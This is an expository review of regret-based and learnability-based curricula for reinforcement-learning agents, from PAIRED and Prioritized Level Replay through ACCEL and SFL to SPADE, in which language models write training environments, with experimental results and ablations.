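PAIRED's adversary received no information about what a maze looks like. Dennis and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's narrow view. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch at a time, and a patch among the adversary's walls looks much like one inside a real maze.

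The samples are small: each percentage comes from 50 trials across only five trained networks, so 18% means nine successes. Dennis and colleagues also chose the settings for the transfer runs using practice layouts that included another labyrinth and another maze. They did the same for the return-minimising adversary, so the comparison is fair, but PAIRED's scores benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the kind of test to expect. Even so, a protagonist that fails Maze more than four times in five is far from the policy in the success theorem.

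### Levels that no agent can solve

For a second comparison, Dennis and colleagues used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. Here the adversary applies extra twisting forces to the robot's joints at every time step instead of building a course. The robot first trained for 100 rounds without an adversary. The adversary could then use forces of up to a tenth of the robot's own strength, and the researchers raised this limit to full strength over the next 300 rounds.

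At full strength, the return-minimising adversary made hopping impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary was equally strong but gained nothing from forces that defeated both agents, so the task remained possible. When Dennis and colleagues varied the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, the PAIRED agent performed better. A developer could have stopped raising the limit on the return-minimising adversary's strength earlier, but would have had to find the right limit by trial and error.

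A regret reward can still fail if the adversary starts out building impossible levels. Dennis and colleagues tried having the adversary go through the 169 tiles in order and place the start, the goal, a wall or nothing at each one. The mazes the agents solved then had an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. Dennis and colleagues think that such an adversary produces mostly impossible mazes before it is trained. The agents can't learn from these, and the adversary can't learn which changes would help because it gets a reward of 0 for every impossible maze. The researchers advise developers to check that even an adversary acting at random can produce solvable levels.

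Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, deal with impossible levels without using regret. Their method, FARR, keeps the return-minimising adversary but gives it a large penalty for any infeasible level. A level is feasible if some policy can reach an expected return of at least λ on it, where λ is a threshold the developer picks. In their example, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets: one within easy reach, one harder to reach and one locked. The robot can search for the bowl or do nothing, and a failed search reduces its reward. An ordinary return-minimising adversary hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to search. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 500, the adversary moves the bowl to the cabinet that is harder to reach, and the robot learns to search every time.

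The Lava World test shows that regret doesn't always rule out hopeless levels. The agent starts on a small platform surrounded by lava and has 20 steps to find a goal it can't see. It loses 1 point per step and 15 for stepping into lava, which ends the episode. The adversary may put the goal in the lava. Most goals in random levels are there, so the agent's best response to those levels is to jump in at once. A return-minimising adversary also teaches it to do this.

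In Lava World, unlike in a sealed maze, some policies do better than others even when the goal is out of reach. An agent that jumps into the lava immediately loses about 15 points, while one that searches in vain loses 20, so searching has a regret of about 5. The regret-maximising adversary therefore placed some goals in the lava, though it placed most on the platform. FARR, with λ set at −10, removed the lava goals and produced the agent with the best worst-case return on the remaining goals.

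This measure favours FARR, because FARR optimises worst-case return on feasible levels. Lanier and colleagues accept that regret suits a developer who wants a broadly capable agent and has no preference among tasks. On three simulated robots pushed by changing forces, choosing levels by regret or at random worked well enough at some thresholds but not at others. FARR also brings back a number that someone has to choose, like POET's score limits. It trains a separate agent on each level to decide whether that level is feasible. Its adversary finds new levels by random search, which would be slow in an environment with as many free parameters as the maze.

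### An adversary that stops exploring and a protagonist that falls behind

PAIRED's adversary has a hard learning problem even when many levels are solvable. It receives a single reward after 52 placements and must learn which ones mattered. Both agents also keep changing, so a maze that once produced a high reward may later produce none. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) traced PAIRED's disappointing results to two failures.

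In mazes, the adversary's entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices, collapsed before training was over, and the adversary settled on a narrow set of designs. In one series of runs, its mazes became emptier as training went on. The agents then did badly on crowded test mazes.

In a car-racing game, the adversary draws a track by placing 12 points. Early in training, it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't, and the protagonist never caught up. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, but the gap remained. After 5 million, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, although the antagonist could, and both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. The adversary was following its reward, which favors easy levels that only the antagonist can solve. Such levels work as a curriculum only if the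 protagonist can learn from them.

Mediratta and colleagues tried a remedy for each failure. They added a bonus for high entropy to keep the adversary and the agents exploring. They also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's choices as well as to earn reward, to help it catch up. In some versions, the antagonist imitated the protagonist too. They trained agents on mazes with at most 25 walls and tested them on 12 harder layouts, with five seeds and 100 episodes per seed.

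| Method | Mean share of test episodes solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation only | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus only | 45% |
| PAIRED with both (one-way imitation) | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Mediratta and colleagues describe the repaired PAIRED as on a par with Robust PLR, which has no learned adversary and instead stores random levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. On two of the 12 layouts, a Labyrinth and a Maze, the solve rate rose from 27% to 77% and from 0% to 26%, respectively, between the original PAIRED and the repaired version.

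On racing tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, the best version combined the entropy bonus with two-way imitation and clearly beat Robust PLR. When the training mazes had up to 60 walls, the bonus worked best without imitation. The entropy bonus helped in all three cases, while imitation helped in some and hurt in others. Imitation makes the two agents more alike, and the adversary's reward depends on the difference between them. If both agents fail in the same way, the estimated regret is zero, even if another policy could do much better.

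The antagonist also takes a lot of compute, since it has to be trained from scratch and isn't used afterward. *PACE* (2026) gives this inefficiency as the reason later researchers turned to replaying stored levels.

### Regret that no amount of training can remove

The failures in mazes and car racing happen because training goes wrong. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that occurs even if training reaches the equilibrium in the theorem. It uses the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm.

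An agent that can't tell the mazes apart can do no better than guess, which gives it an expected return of 0 in each. The best policy for either maze alone would return 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both. Turning left more often would lower its regret in one maze and raise it in the other.

If the adversary can also offer ordinary mazes, which give a reward of at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, even an agent that can't solve any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there. The adversary therefore keeps offering only the two T-mazes, each half the time, and the agent gets no practice in ordinary mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails everywhere else is still a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret, 1, is as low as possible. The success theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that one policy can succeed on every solvable level, and no policy can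 succeed in both T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. It first trains an agent and an adversary in the usual way. It then sets aside the levels the adversary chose and freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could have arisen on them. In the next stage, the adversary chooses from the remaining levels, and the agent learns only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones. In the example, the second stage would consist of ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't increase the largest regret on the rest.

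A game with 64 levers shows how large the effect can be. One lever gives a reward of 1 and the others give −1. The teacher can show the agent which lever is right or hide it, and hiding it makes all rewards and penalties ten times as large. When the answer is hidden, an agent that guesses gets about −9.7 on average, and the best possible return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. A regret-maximising teacher trained its agent almost entirely on games where the answer was hidden. The agent then guessed correctly about once in 64 times, the best possible rate, but it also failed when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent did equally well when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

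In the maze version of the experiment, the regret-maximising teacher again chose almost only T-mazes, and its agents solved fewer ordinary mazes than ReMiDi's. In another version, the teacher could blindfold the agent, and the regret-maximising teacher nearly always did. Its agents still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that can't be removed. They acknowledge that learning has not stalled in this way on many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy can do well on every level, and the rough estimates of regret that teachers use in practice also make the problem less severe. They expect it to matter more as the estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires a way to tell whether a series of observations could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could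 calculate this exactly in their small environments, but it is often unknown elsewhere. ReMiDi's guarantees, like PAIRED's, hold only at an equilibrium.

### Generated teammates that sabotage the agent

A teacher has another way to raise regret if it generates something that reacts to the agent, rather than a fixed maze. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, such as another cook in a shared kitchen. The teacher generates the partners. The regret for a partner is the return the partner achieves with the best possible teammate minus the return it achieves with the agent in training.

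A generated partner can raise regret by working well with its ideal teammate and ruining the task for everyone else. Wang, Nativi and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks competently but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The ideal teammate keeps its distance, so the pair does well. Any other teammate eventually gets too close, and then no more dishes can be finished. Regret is high, but the agent learns little about cooperation because nothing it does after the stop affects the outcome.

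PAIRED's mazes don't have this problem, because the adversary fixes the level at the start and can't respond to what the protagonist does. The hopper's adversary acts at every step, but it sees only the time, not the robot, so it can't wait for a particular mistake either.

To remove the incentive for sabotage, ROTATE measures regret from every situation the partner reaches in training, including those it reaches with the agent, rather than only from the start of the episode. It also rewards the partner for how well the best possible teammate could still do from each situation, so the chef loses this reward whenever it blocks the kitchen. In a small test game, each player could choose one of two cooperative actions or a sabotage action that took a point from the team and ended the game. Partners trained on regret measured only from the start were almost certain to choose sabotage in over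 a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues then compared training methods on six cooperative tasks, five of them kitchens from the game Overcooked. ROTATE's agents had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners on five of the six. The exception was a kitchen in which each cook can work alone, where training with partners that minimised the agent's return worked best. A version of PAIRED adapted to generate partners did comparatively badly. This may be partly because its regret objective rewards partners for sabotage, but it also trained all its networks at the same time, while ROTATE trained a new partner in each round and kept the old ones for the agent to practise with.

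More helpful partners were not always better for training. In one kitchen, agents did best with new partners when the reward for competence was moderate. A larger reward produced partners that were easy to work with but taught the agents less. In the sixth task, where two agents gather apples together, agents did better as the reward for competence increased.

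## Replaying and editing levels, and whether the scores measure regret

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build useful mazes, and many of the method's problems come from that learning. Robust PLR avoids these problems by replaying randomly generated levels. It has no antagonist to compare with the student, so it has to estimate regret from the student's own play.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, worked with games that build each level from a number called a seed. Their teacher, PLR, needs no information about how the game turns seeds into levels, as long as it can load the same seed again. Training repeats four steps:

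1. The teacher decides at random whether the student will play a new level or an old one.
2. For a new level, it draws an unused seed. For an old one, it picks from its list, favouring levels with high scores and levels that the student hasn't played for a long time.
3. The student plays an episode and learns from it.
4. The teacher gives the level a new score and records when the student played it.

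The score depends on the student's value function, a part of its neural network that predicts the return still to come. The teacher compares these predictions with what happened in the episode and averages the size of the errors. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel reason that the errors are small on levels the student has mastered and on levels far too hard for it, where it has learned to expect failure. The errors should be large on levels the student has begun to solve but doesn't solve consistently.

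A score describes the student at the time it last played the level, so old scores become unreliable. The teacher therefore mixes two distributions:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

P(score) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1. P(staleness) is proportional to the number of episodes since the student last played the level. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the probabilities for three levels might be as follows.

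| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | P(score) | P(staleness) | P(replay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The lowest-ranked level is more likely to be chosen than the middle one because its score is the oldest. In the main experiments β was 0.1, which raises 1/rank to the tenth power. The second-ranked level then gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so almost all the choices made by score go to the top-ranked level until its score falls.

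Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels. Test returns averaged 28% higher with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) than with uniform sampling of levels, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games. A version of the teacher by Matiisen and colleagues, which chooses levels by the slope of the learning curve, improved on uniform sampling by 3%. PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness. In one family of mazes, PLR with 6,000 training levels beat uniform sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion possible levels, though this comparison used only three runs.

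### Why the robust version learns only from replayed levels

In the original PLR, the student learns from every episode, including those on new random levels. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) treat this as a game with two teachers, one that proposes random levels and one that replays the levels with the highest regret. Training on the random levels favours policies that do well on typical levels, even if they do badly in the worst case.

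Suppose a fraction p of the training episodes comes from the regret-maximising teacher. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the student's largest regret is above the lowest achievable value by at most

2 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × (1 − p)

If returns range from 0 to 1 and half the episodes are replays, this margin is 1. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The margin shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, the value at which the student learns only from replayed levels.

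The teacher still has to find new levels, so in Robust PLR the student plays them without learning from them. These episodes only provide a score, and a level enters a buffer of limited size if its score is high enough. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues call it counterintuitive to discard part of the student's experience, but Robust PLR did better than the original PLR in their transfer tests. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher ranks levels by true regret.

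They also combined the two approaches, using PAIRED's adversary to generate levels and replaying those with the highest estimated regret. In car racing, where PAIRED's own tracks had become too simple, the combination produced complex tracks again.

### ACCEL: editing the levels worth replaying

A random generator makes each level from scratch, so it can't build on a level that has already proved useful. This matters more in large design spaces, where useful levels are rarer. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds mutation, as in POET, in a teacher called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels).

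After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy of the level. In a maze, it adds or removes walls or moves the goal. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the copy to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms.

ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little. This can fail in a maze, where one wall may block the only route and reduce regret to zero, but the teacher scores every edited copy before the student can train on it. Small edits can also vary what the student has to learn. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three edited copies of one maze that look alike at the start but require the student to go in different directions.

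On a trimmed average, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the test episodes in mazes designed by people, and Robust PLR's agents solved less than 80%. On much larger random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, ACCEL's agents solved 53% and Robust PLR's solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained walkers on POET's obstacle course. The table shows the share of test episodes solved, averaged over ten runs, when the teachers controlled five terrain settings.

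| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Hardest terrains by POET's thresholds | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's buffer held more and more of the hardest terrains as training went on, although nothing in its score rewards high stumps or wide gaps. In the version with eight settings, a run used less than 0.5% of the environment steps of the original POET, or less than 0.05% according to the paper's introduction. But ACCEL's generalist agents had low success rates on six settings modelled on terrains that POET's specialists had solved, though nine of the ten runs solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. This comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because POET's walkers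 each practised on one fixed terrain, while the test generated new terrain from the same settings for each attempt.

When Parker-Holder and colleagues added editing to Robust PLR without starting from simple levels, performance improved for both mazes and walkers. Starting from simple levels mattered more for walkers than for mazes. The researchers point out that some environments may not have a simple starting level. In hide-and-seek, for example, a level that is easy for the agents may need a complicated layout.

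### Two stand-ins for regret

Robust PLR and ACCEL need an estimate of regret that doesn't require the best possible policy. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proposed two, both based on the value function. V(sₜ) is the return that the student predicts from its situation at step t. The error of one prediction, judged by the next reward and the next prediction, is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones, and replaces negative totals with zero before averaging over the episode:

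PVL = average over t of max(δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, 0)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the weights fall. PVL is high when the student does better than it predicted. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is heavily biased, because it compares the student with its own current play. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the student has ever had on the level, R_max, as its standard:

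MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − V(sₜ))

Suppose success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0, γ and λ are both 1, and the student's prediction stays the same throughout the episode.

| Level | Success rate | Prediction | Average PVL | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, predicted correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered, predicted too low | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
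| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the half-solved level, the student beats its prediction by 0.5 in half the episodes, so the average PVL is 0.25. More generally, if the prediction equals the success rate p, the average PVL is p(1 − p), which is the level's learnability. MaxMC is then 1 − p, which is the true regret, provided the student has succeeded at least once. Both scores are reasonable when the predictions are accurate.

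An inaccurate prediction can put a mastered level at the top of the list. In the example, PVL ranks the mastered level with the low prediction above the half-solved one. Such errors are likely when the student sees only part of its surroundings. If an easy level and a hard one look the same at the start, the best prediction is an average of the two, so the student keeps doing better than predicted on the easy one. Neither score identifies the never-solved level, although its regret is the highest in the table.

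### An audit of the scores

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) investigated the scores after PLR and ACCEL failed to beat random levels on a task with several robots. In their simulator, JaxNav, wheeled robots must cross an 11-by-11-metre map to reach their goals without hitting the walls or one another. Each robot observes distance readings from a laser scanner, its speed and the direction of its goal.

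For the audit, Rutherford and colleagues used the single-robot version and the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC. They ran the agent on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. The agent then played these levels again, and the researchers compared its success rate on each level with the level's PVL, MaxMC and learnability.

MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. On levels that can be solved, regret should fall as the success rate rises, so MaxMC tends to favour the wrong levels. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability but varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as the most learnable ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value prediction in an environment that the agent can only partly observe.

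The paper's abstract describes the scores as correlating with success rate instead of regret, which is a strong claim to base on a slight correlation measured with one agent in one environment. The contents of the buffers are better evidence that the teachers choose badly. Averaged over training, the student's mean success rate on the stored levels was about 85% for PLR and 94–97% for ACCEL, and the median was at least 95% for both. Much of the students' training therefore went into levels they had already mastered. Mean learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25, hardly higher than the 0.01 measured for a batch of random levels.

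### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimates with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the student succeeds at the level. Success gives the student a good example to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The formula comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed for two simple learning problems that choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at that step.

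Sampling for Learnability (SFL) chooses levels without a value function. It generates a large batch of random levels, 5,000 by default. The student plays them without learning, and SFL calculates its success rate on each. SFL then stores the levels with the highest learnability, 1,000 by default, in a buffer. The student trains on these levels for the next 50 updates, along with new random ones in some settings. SFL then builds a new buffer, so its scores never become very old.

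The levels that SFL selected had a mean learnability of 0.22, and the student solved them 59% of the time. Finding them takes a lot of extra play, but play without learning is fast in simulators that run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. In mazes, the search took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle. Training a single robot took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 minutes with ordinary PLR and 84 minutes with Robust PLR. Training several robots took about 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL.

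### Testing each agent on its own worst levels

Researchers had usually compared curricula by testing the agents on a few levels designed by people. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary and don't test whether an agent is robust in its worst cases. They proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable, and have the agent play each of them ten times.
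2. Find the α% of levels on which this agent had the lowest success rate.
3. Have the agent play those levels again, and report only its average success rate in the new episodes.

The result is close to what risk analysts call conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst α% of cases. The third step removes a selection bias. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every one of the 10,000 levels. With only ten episodes per level, it will be unlucky on some of them, and its measured success rate on the worst 1% will be about 43%. If it plays those 100 levels again, its success rate will return to about 80%.

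Curriculum researchers built this procedure to compare teachers, but it also tests for failures, because it searches for the levels where a trained agent does worst. It also estimates risk in a way, because the levels come from a stated distribution. But a random generator defines that distribution, which may differ greatly from the situations a real robot would face. Random search is also likely to miss a failure that occurs on one level in a million.

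SFL's training score would be a poor guide for this test because a solvable level on which the agent always fails has a learnability of 0, the same as a mastered level. SFL skips such a level until the agent happens to succeed on it, but a tester would want to find it first.

### Results in four domains

With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates across the 10,000 levels, but SFL's agents did better on their worst levels. In mazes, most methods also did about equally well on the human-designed tests, and SFL again did better on the worst levels. With four robots, SFL beat the other methods on both human-designed and random maps. The fourth domain, XLand-Minigrid, is a collection of 3 million small tasks with varying rules and goals. SFL did better there than PLR and random choice for the same computing time. ACCEL could not be used because the tasks came from a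 fixed database and could not be edited.

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether SFL's advantage came from its score or from the rest of the algorithm. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability as the score, and SFL did worse when it used PVL. They also tried giving an equal score to every level that the student solved sometimes but not always. This was worse than p(1 − p) but still beat PLR and ACCEL in the single-robot task, so part of the gain comes from leaving out the levels the student always or never solves.

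In another experiment, regret itself worked as a training score when all the levels were solvable. For the single robot, Rutherford and colleagues trained agents on solvable levels ranked by 1 − p, which is close to true regret in a task where only success matters. These agents performed as well as SFL's. The same score did badly when the random levels could be impossible, because every impossible level has a score of 1. Developers usually don't know which levels are solvable.

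Rutherford and colleagues apply SFL only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and suggest using the variance of the returns instead for tasks with more complex outcomes. Luck can distort SFL's scores, as it can for other teachers that favour intermediate difficulty. SFL also depends on random generation, which may find almost no valid levels in a very large design space. Editing was meant to solve that problem, and ACCEL improved when it used SFL's score, which suggests that developers can combine the two.

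### Convergence, unstable students and small budgets

The audit's conclusion still holds despite the convergence proof in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If the teacher uses a poor estimate of regret, convergence doesn't make the student's policy a minimax regret policy.

A student may also lose its ability to learn. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters. In the largest tasks, PLR kept giving high PVL scores to levels with low learnability that the student rarely solved. The audit had found buffers full of levels that were too easy, so the score can favor levels that are too hard as well as levels that are too easy.

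During the same runs, the student network's weights kept growing and its value predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. Obando-Ceron and colleagues limited the size of the weights and had the value function predict probabilities for ranges of return instead of a single number. Solve rates and returns rose, while the rules for choosing levels and the amount of play stayed the same. Without the changes, extending training on the small tasks from 2 billion to 5 billion steps brought little benefit, and returns fell.

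The changes helped students trained with PLR, ACCEL, SFL and random levels. Random selection uses no score, so some poor results that researchers have blamed on the curriculum may come from the student. But this doesn't show that the regret estimates are accurate. With the stabilised student, PLR's levels became more learnable in the medium tasks, but in the large tasks they became less learnable late in training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used a single learning algorithm and make no claim about what causes the decline. They also didn't repeat the audit's comparison of scores with success rates.

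SFL's search for good levels is impractical if each new level uses a lot of resources, such as time on a real machine. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) allows each student only 50 training levels. Its teacher, SHED, is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. SHED observes the student's performance on a fixed set of 10 to 15 evaluation levels and chooses the next training level. Its reward is the total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Because each real student history requires training a student, a generative model adds synthetic histories to the teacher's training data.

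This reward measures learning progress directly and needs no estimate of regret. Averaged over five runs, SHED's students did better on new levels than students trained with ACCEL, PAIRED or randomly chosen levels in a lunar-landing game, on the walker's terrain and in mazes. The comparison is weak evidence about ACCEL in its usual setting, since each student had about 1,000 updates here and 30,000 in the original walker experiments. It also does not test any regret score separately, so it does not change the audit's finding. The teacher must first practise on 50 earlier students, using about 2,500 levels, so SHED saves effort only if a developer has many students to train.

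## Language models that write training environments

The teachers described so far choose settings, such as the walls of a maze or the height of stumps, within a space that people have built. This is harder when the agent is a language model, because its tasks may include processing a refund or finding a fault in a simulated machine, and no short list of settings covers them all. Several research groups therefore use a language model as the teacher and have it write tasks or whole environments, often as programs that include the rules, the tools and the code that scores the agent.

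*Dreaming in Code* has a language model write levels as code within the usual teacher-student loop. The methods below differ mainly in the teacher's utility function. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student does part of the teacher's job by using its diagnosed failures to reconfigure its own environment generator between training rounds. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPADE* that this generator has a fixed set of parameters, so the student can tune it but doesn't write new environment code.

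### One model as designer and agent

SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments) uses a single language model as both the designer, or teacher, and the agent, with different instructions for each role. Training in either role updates the same weights.

The designer writes a Python program with two main functions. One sets up a level and returns the first observation. The other takes the agent's action, updates the level and returns a new observation and a reward. This format works for a puzzle with one answer and for a simulated shop that the agent runs over many turns.

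The designer starts from a document, which in the games experiments comes from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts. Late in one run, the designer turned a textbook problem about heating a gas into a laboratory where the agent controls the heating and takes measurements. It also draws on a memory of up to 200 earlier environments and makes variations of those with high regret.

A second call to the same model reads the finished program and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight or strategy and forbid it to reveal the exact answer. The agent then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the program estimates regret as

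Regret ≈ (mean return with the hint) − (mean return without the hint)

In the table, the first row comes from a logged task about audio. The other rows are invented to show the remaining cases.

| Environment | Return without hint | Return with hint | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier: the agent can do better with help | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Intractable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
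| Solvable, but the hint misleads | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The hinted agent takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. Its success shows that an environment is solvable, and the gap between its performance and the student's shows how much the student could still gain. Unlike the antagonist, the hinted agent has the student's weights, so it requires extra play but no extra training. It can also outperform the student from the first round, because the hint's writer has read the program.

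The last row of the table should not occur with a perfect player, who would ignore bad advice, but an actual model may follow it. In the runs with 4 and 8 billion parameters, average regret fell below zero for long stretches. It stayed positive only with the 30-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues count negative values as zero, so an environment with a misleading hint gets no more reward for regret than one the agent has mastered, even if the agent could learn a lot from it.

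### What the theorem assumes and what the designer earns

Liu and colleagues prove that, at an equilibrium in which the designer and the agent each play a single fixed strategy, regret is zero and the agent performs as well as its training allows in every valid environment. They assume that a hint always raises the agent's return to the best level it could reach without one, and that training can produce an agent that performs equally well without hints.

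These assumptions fail if the hint contains information that the agent has no other way to get. Suppose an environment asks for a random four-digit code and the hint gives the code. The hinted agent always succeeds, the unaided agent almost never does, and regret stays near 1 however long training continues. Beukman and colleagues showed the same problem with their T-shaped mazes. The ban on exact answers reduces the risk, but a hint can still reveal a lot. In one of SPADE's logged tasks, a hint that gave the solution pattern almost explicitly raised the average return from 0 to 1. The theorem also treats hints as fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that learns to write hints that raise its own reward.

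In practice, the designer's reward is a mixture:

Designer's reward = 0.4 × (scaled regret) + 0.6 × (difficulty score)

The difficulty score is highest when the agent wins 40% to 60% of its games without the hint, and it falls steadily outside that range. An environment that the agent wins half the time, with or without the hint, therefore gets a reward of 0.6, while one that it always wins with the hint but never without it gets 0.4. Most of the reward comes from intermediate difficulty, as with the goals of Florensa and colleagues, and regret mainly separates environments of similar difficulty.

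Chance also affects the regret part. Liu and colleagues scale regret by 0.15, so a gap of that size should give the maximum. If the agent has a 50% chance of winning each game with or without the hint, its win rate over 16 games with the hint will still be more than 0.15 higher than over 16 games without it almost one time in five.

### SPADE's gains and ablations

In the main experiments, the designer wrote games. Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, open-weight language models from Alibaba, and tested them on eight benchmarks not used in training. Two benchmarks cover competition mathematics, one covers science questions, one covers programming problems and four cover generated reasoning puzzles. They trained one comparison model on a fixed pool of games that the same Qwen3 model had written in advance, and another on RLVE, a set of 400 human-built environments with adjustable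 difficulty.

| Model size | Untrained | Fixed pool | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

About four fifths of the largest model's gain came from the reasoning puzzles, the benchmarks closest to the training games. The model's scores in competition mathematics rose by about a point. RLVE did better than SPADE in mathematics at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, RLVE lowered the mathematics scores below those of the untrained model, which explains part of SPADE's wider lead at that size.

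All the methods trained for 400 iterations, but they did not use equal compute. SPADE adds 16 plays with the hint for every 64 ordinary plays of an environment, and it also uses compute to write the environments and train the designer.

The ablations, in which Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method, used the largest model.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
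| Different designer reward, without hints | 55.9 |
| Two kinds of reasoning skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

Without documents, the designer kept writing the same game, at one stage producing 41 rotating mazes in a row. By one measure of variety, 100 of its environments were equivalent to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 for the full method.

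The lowest score is harder to interpret because that version lacks both the memory and designer training. Removing only the memory lowered the score by about 5 points, so the lack of designer training probably explains much of the drop, but no run removed designer training alone. The pool from GPT-5.5 also differs from SPADE in several ways. It is fixed, has no memory, and was written by a stronger model.

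The alternative reward without hints scored an environment by how far the agent's return differed from its recent average for that skill. Training with it produced about 70% of SPADE's gain, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on hints. No version used the difficulty score alone, so the results don't show how much regret adds to it. The figures come from each run's best checkpoint on these same eight benchmarks, which inflates every trained version's scores and makes small differences less reliable.

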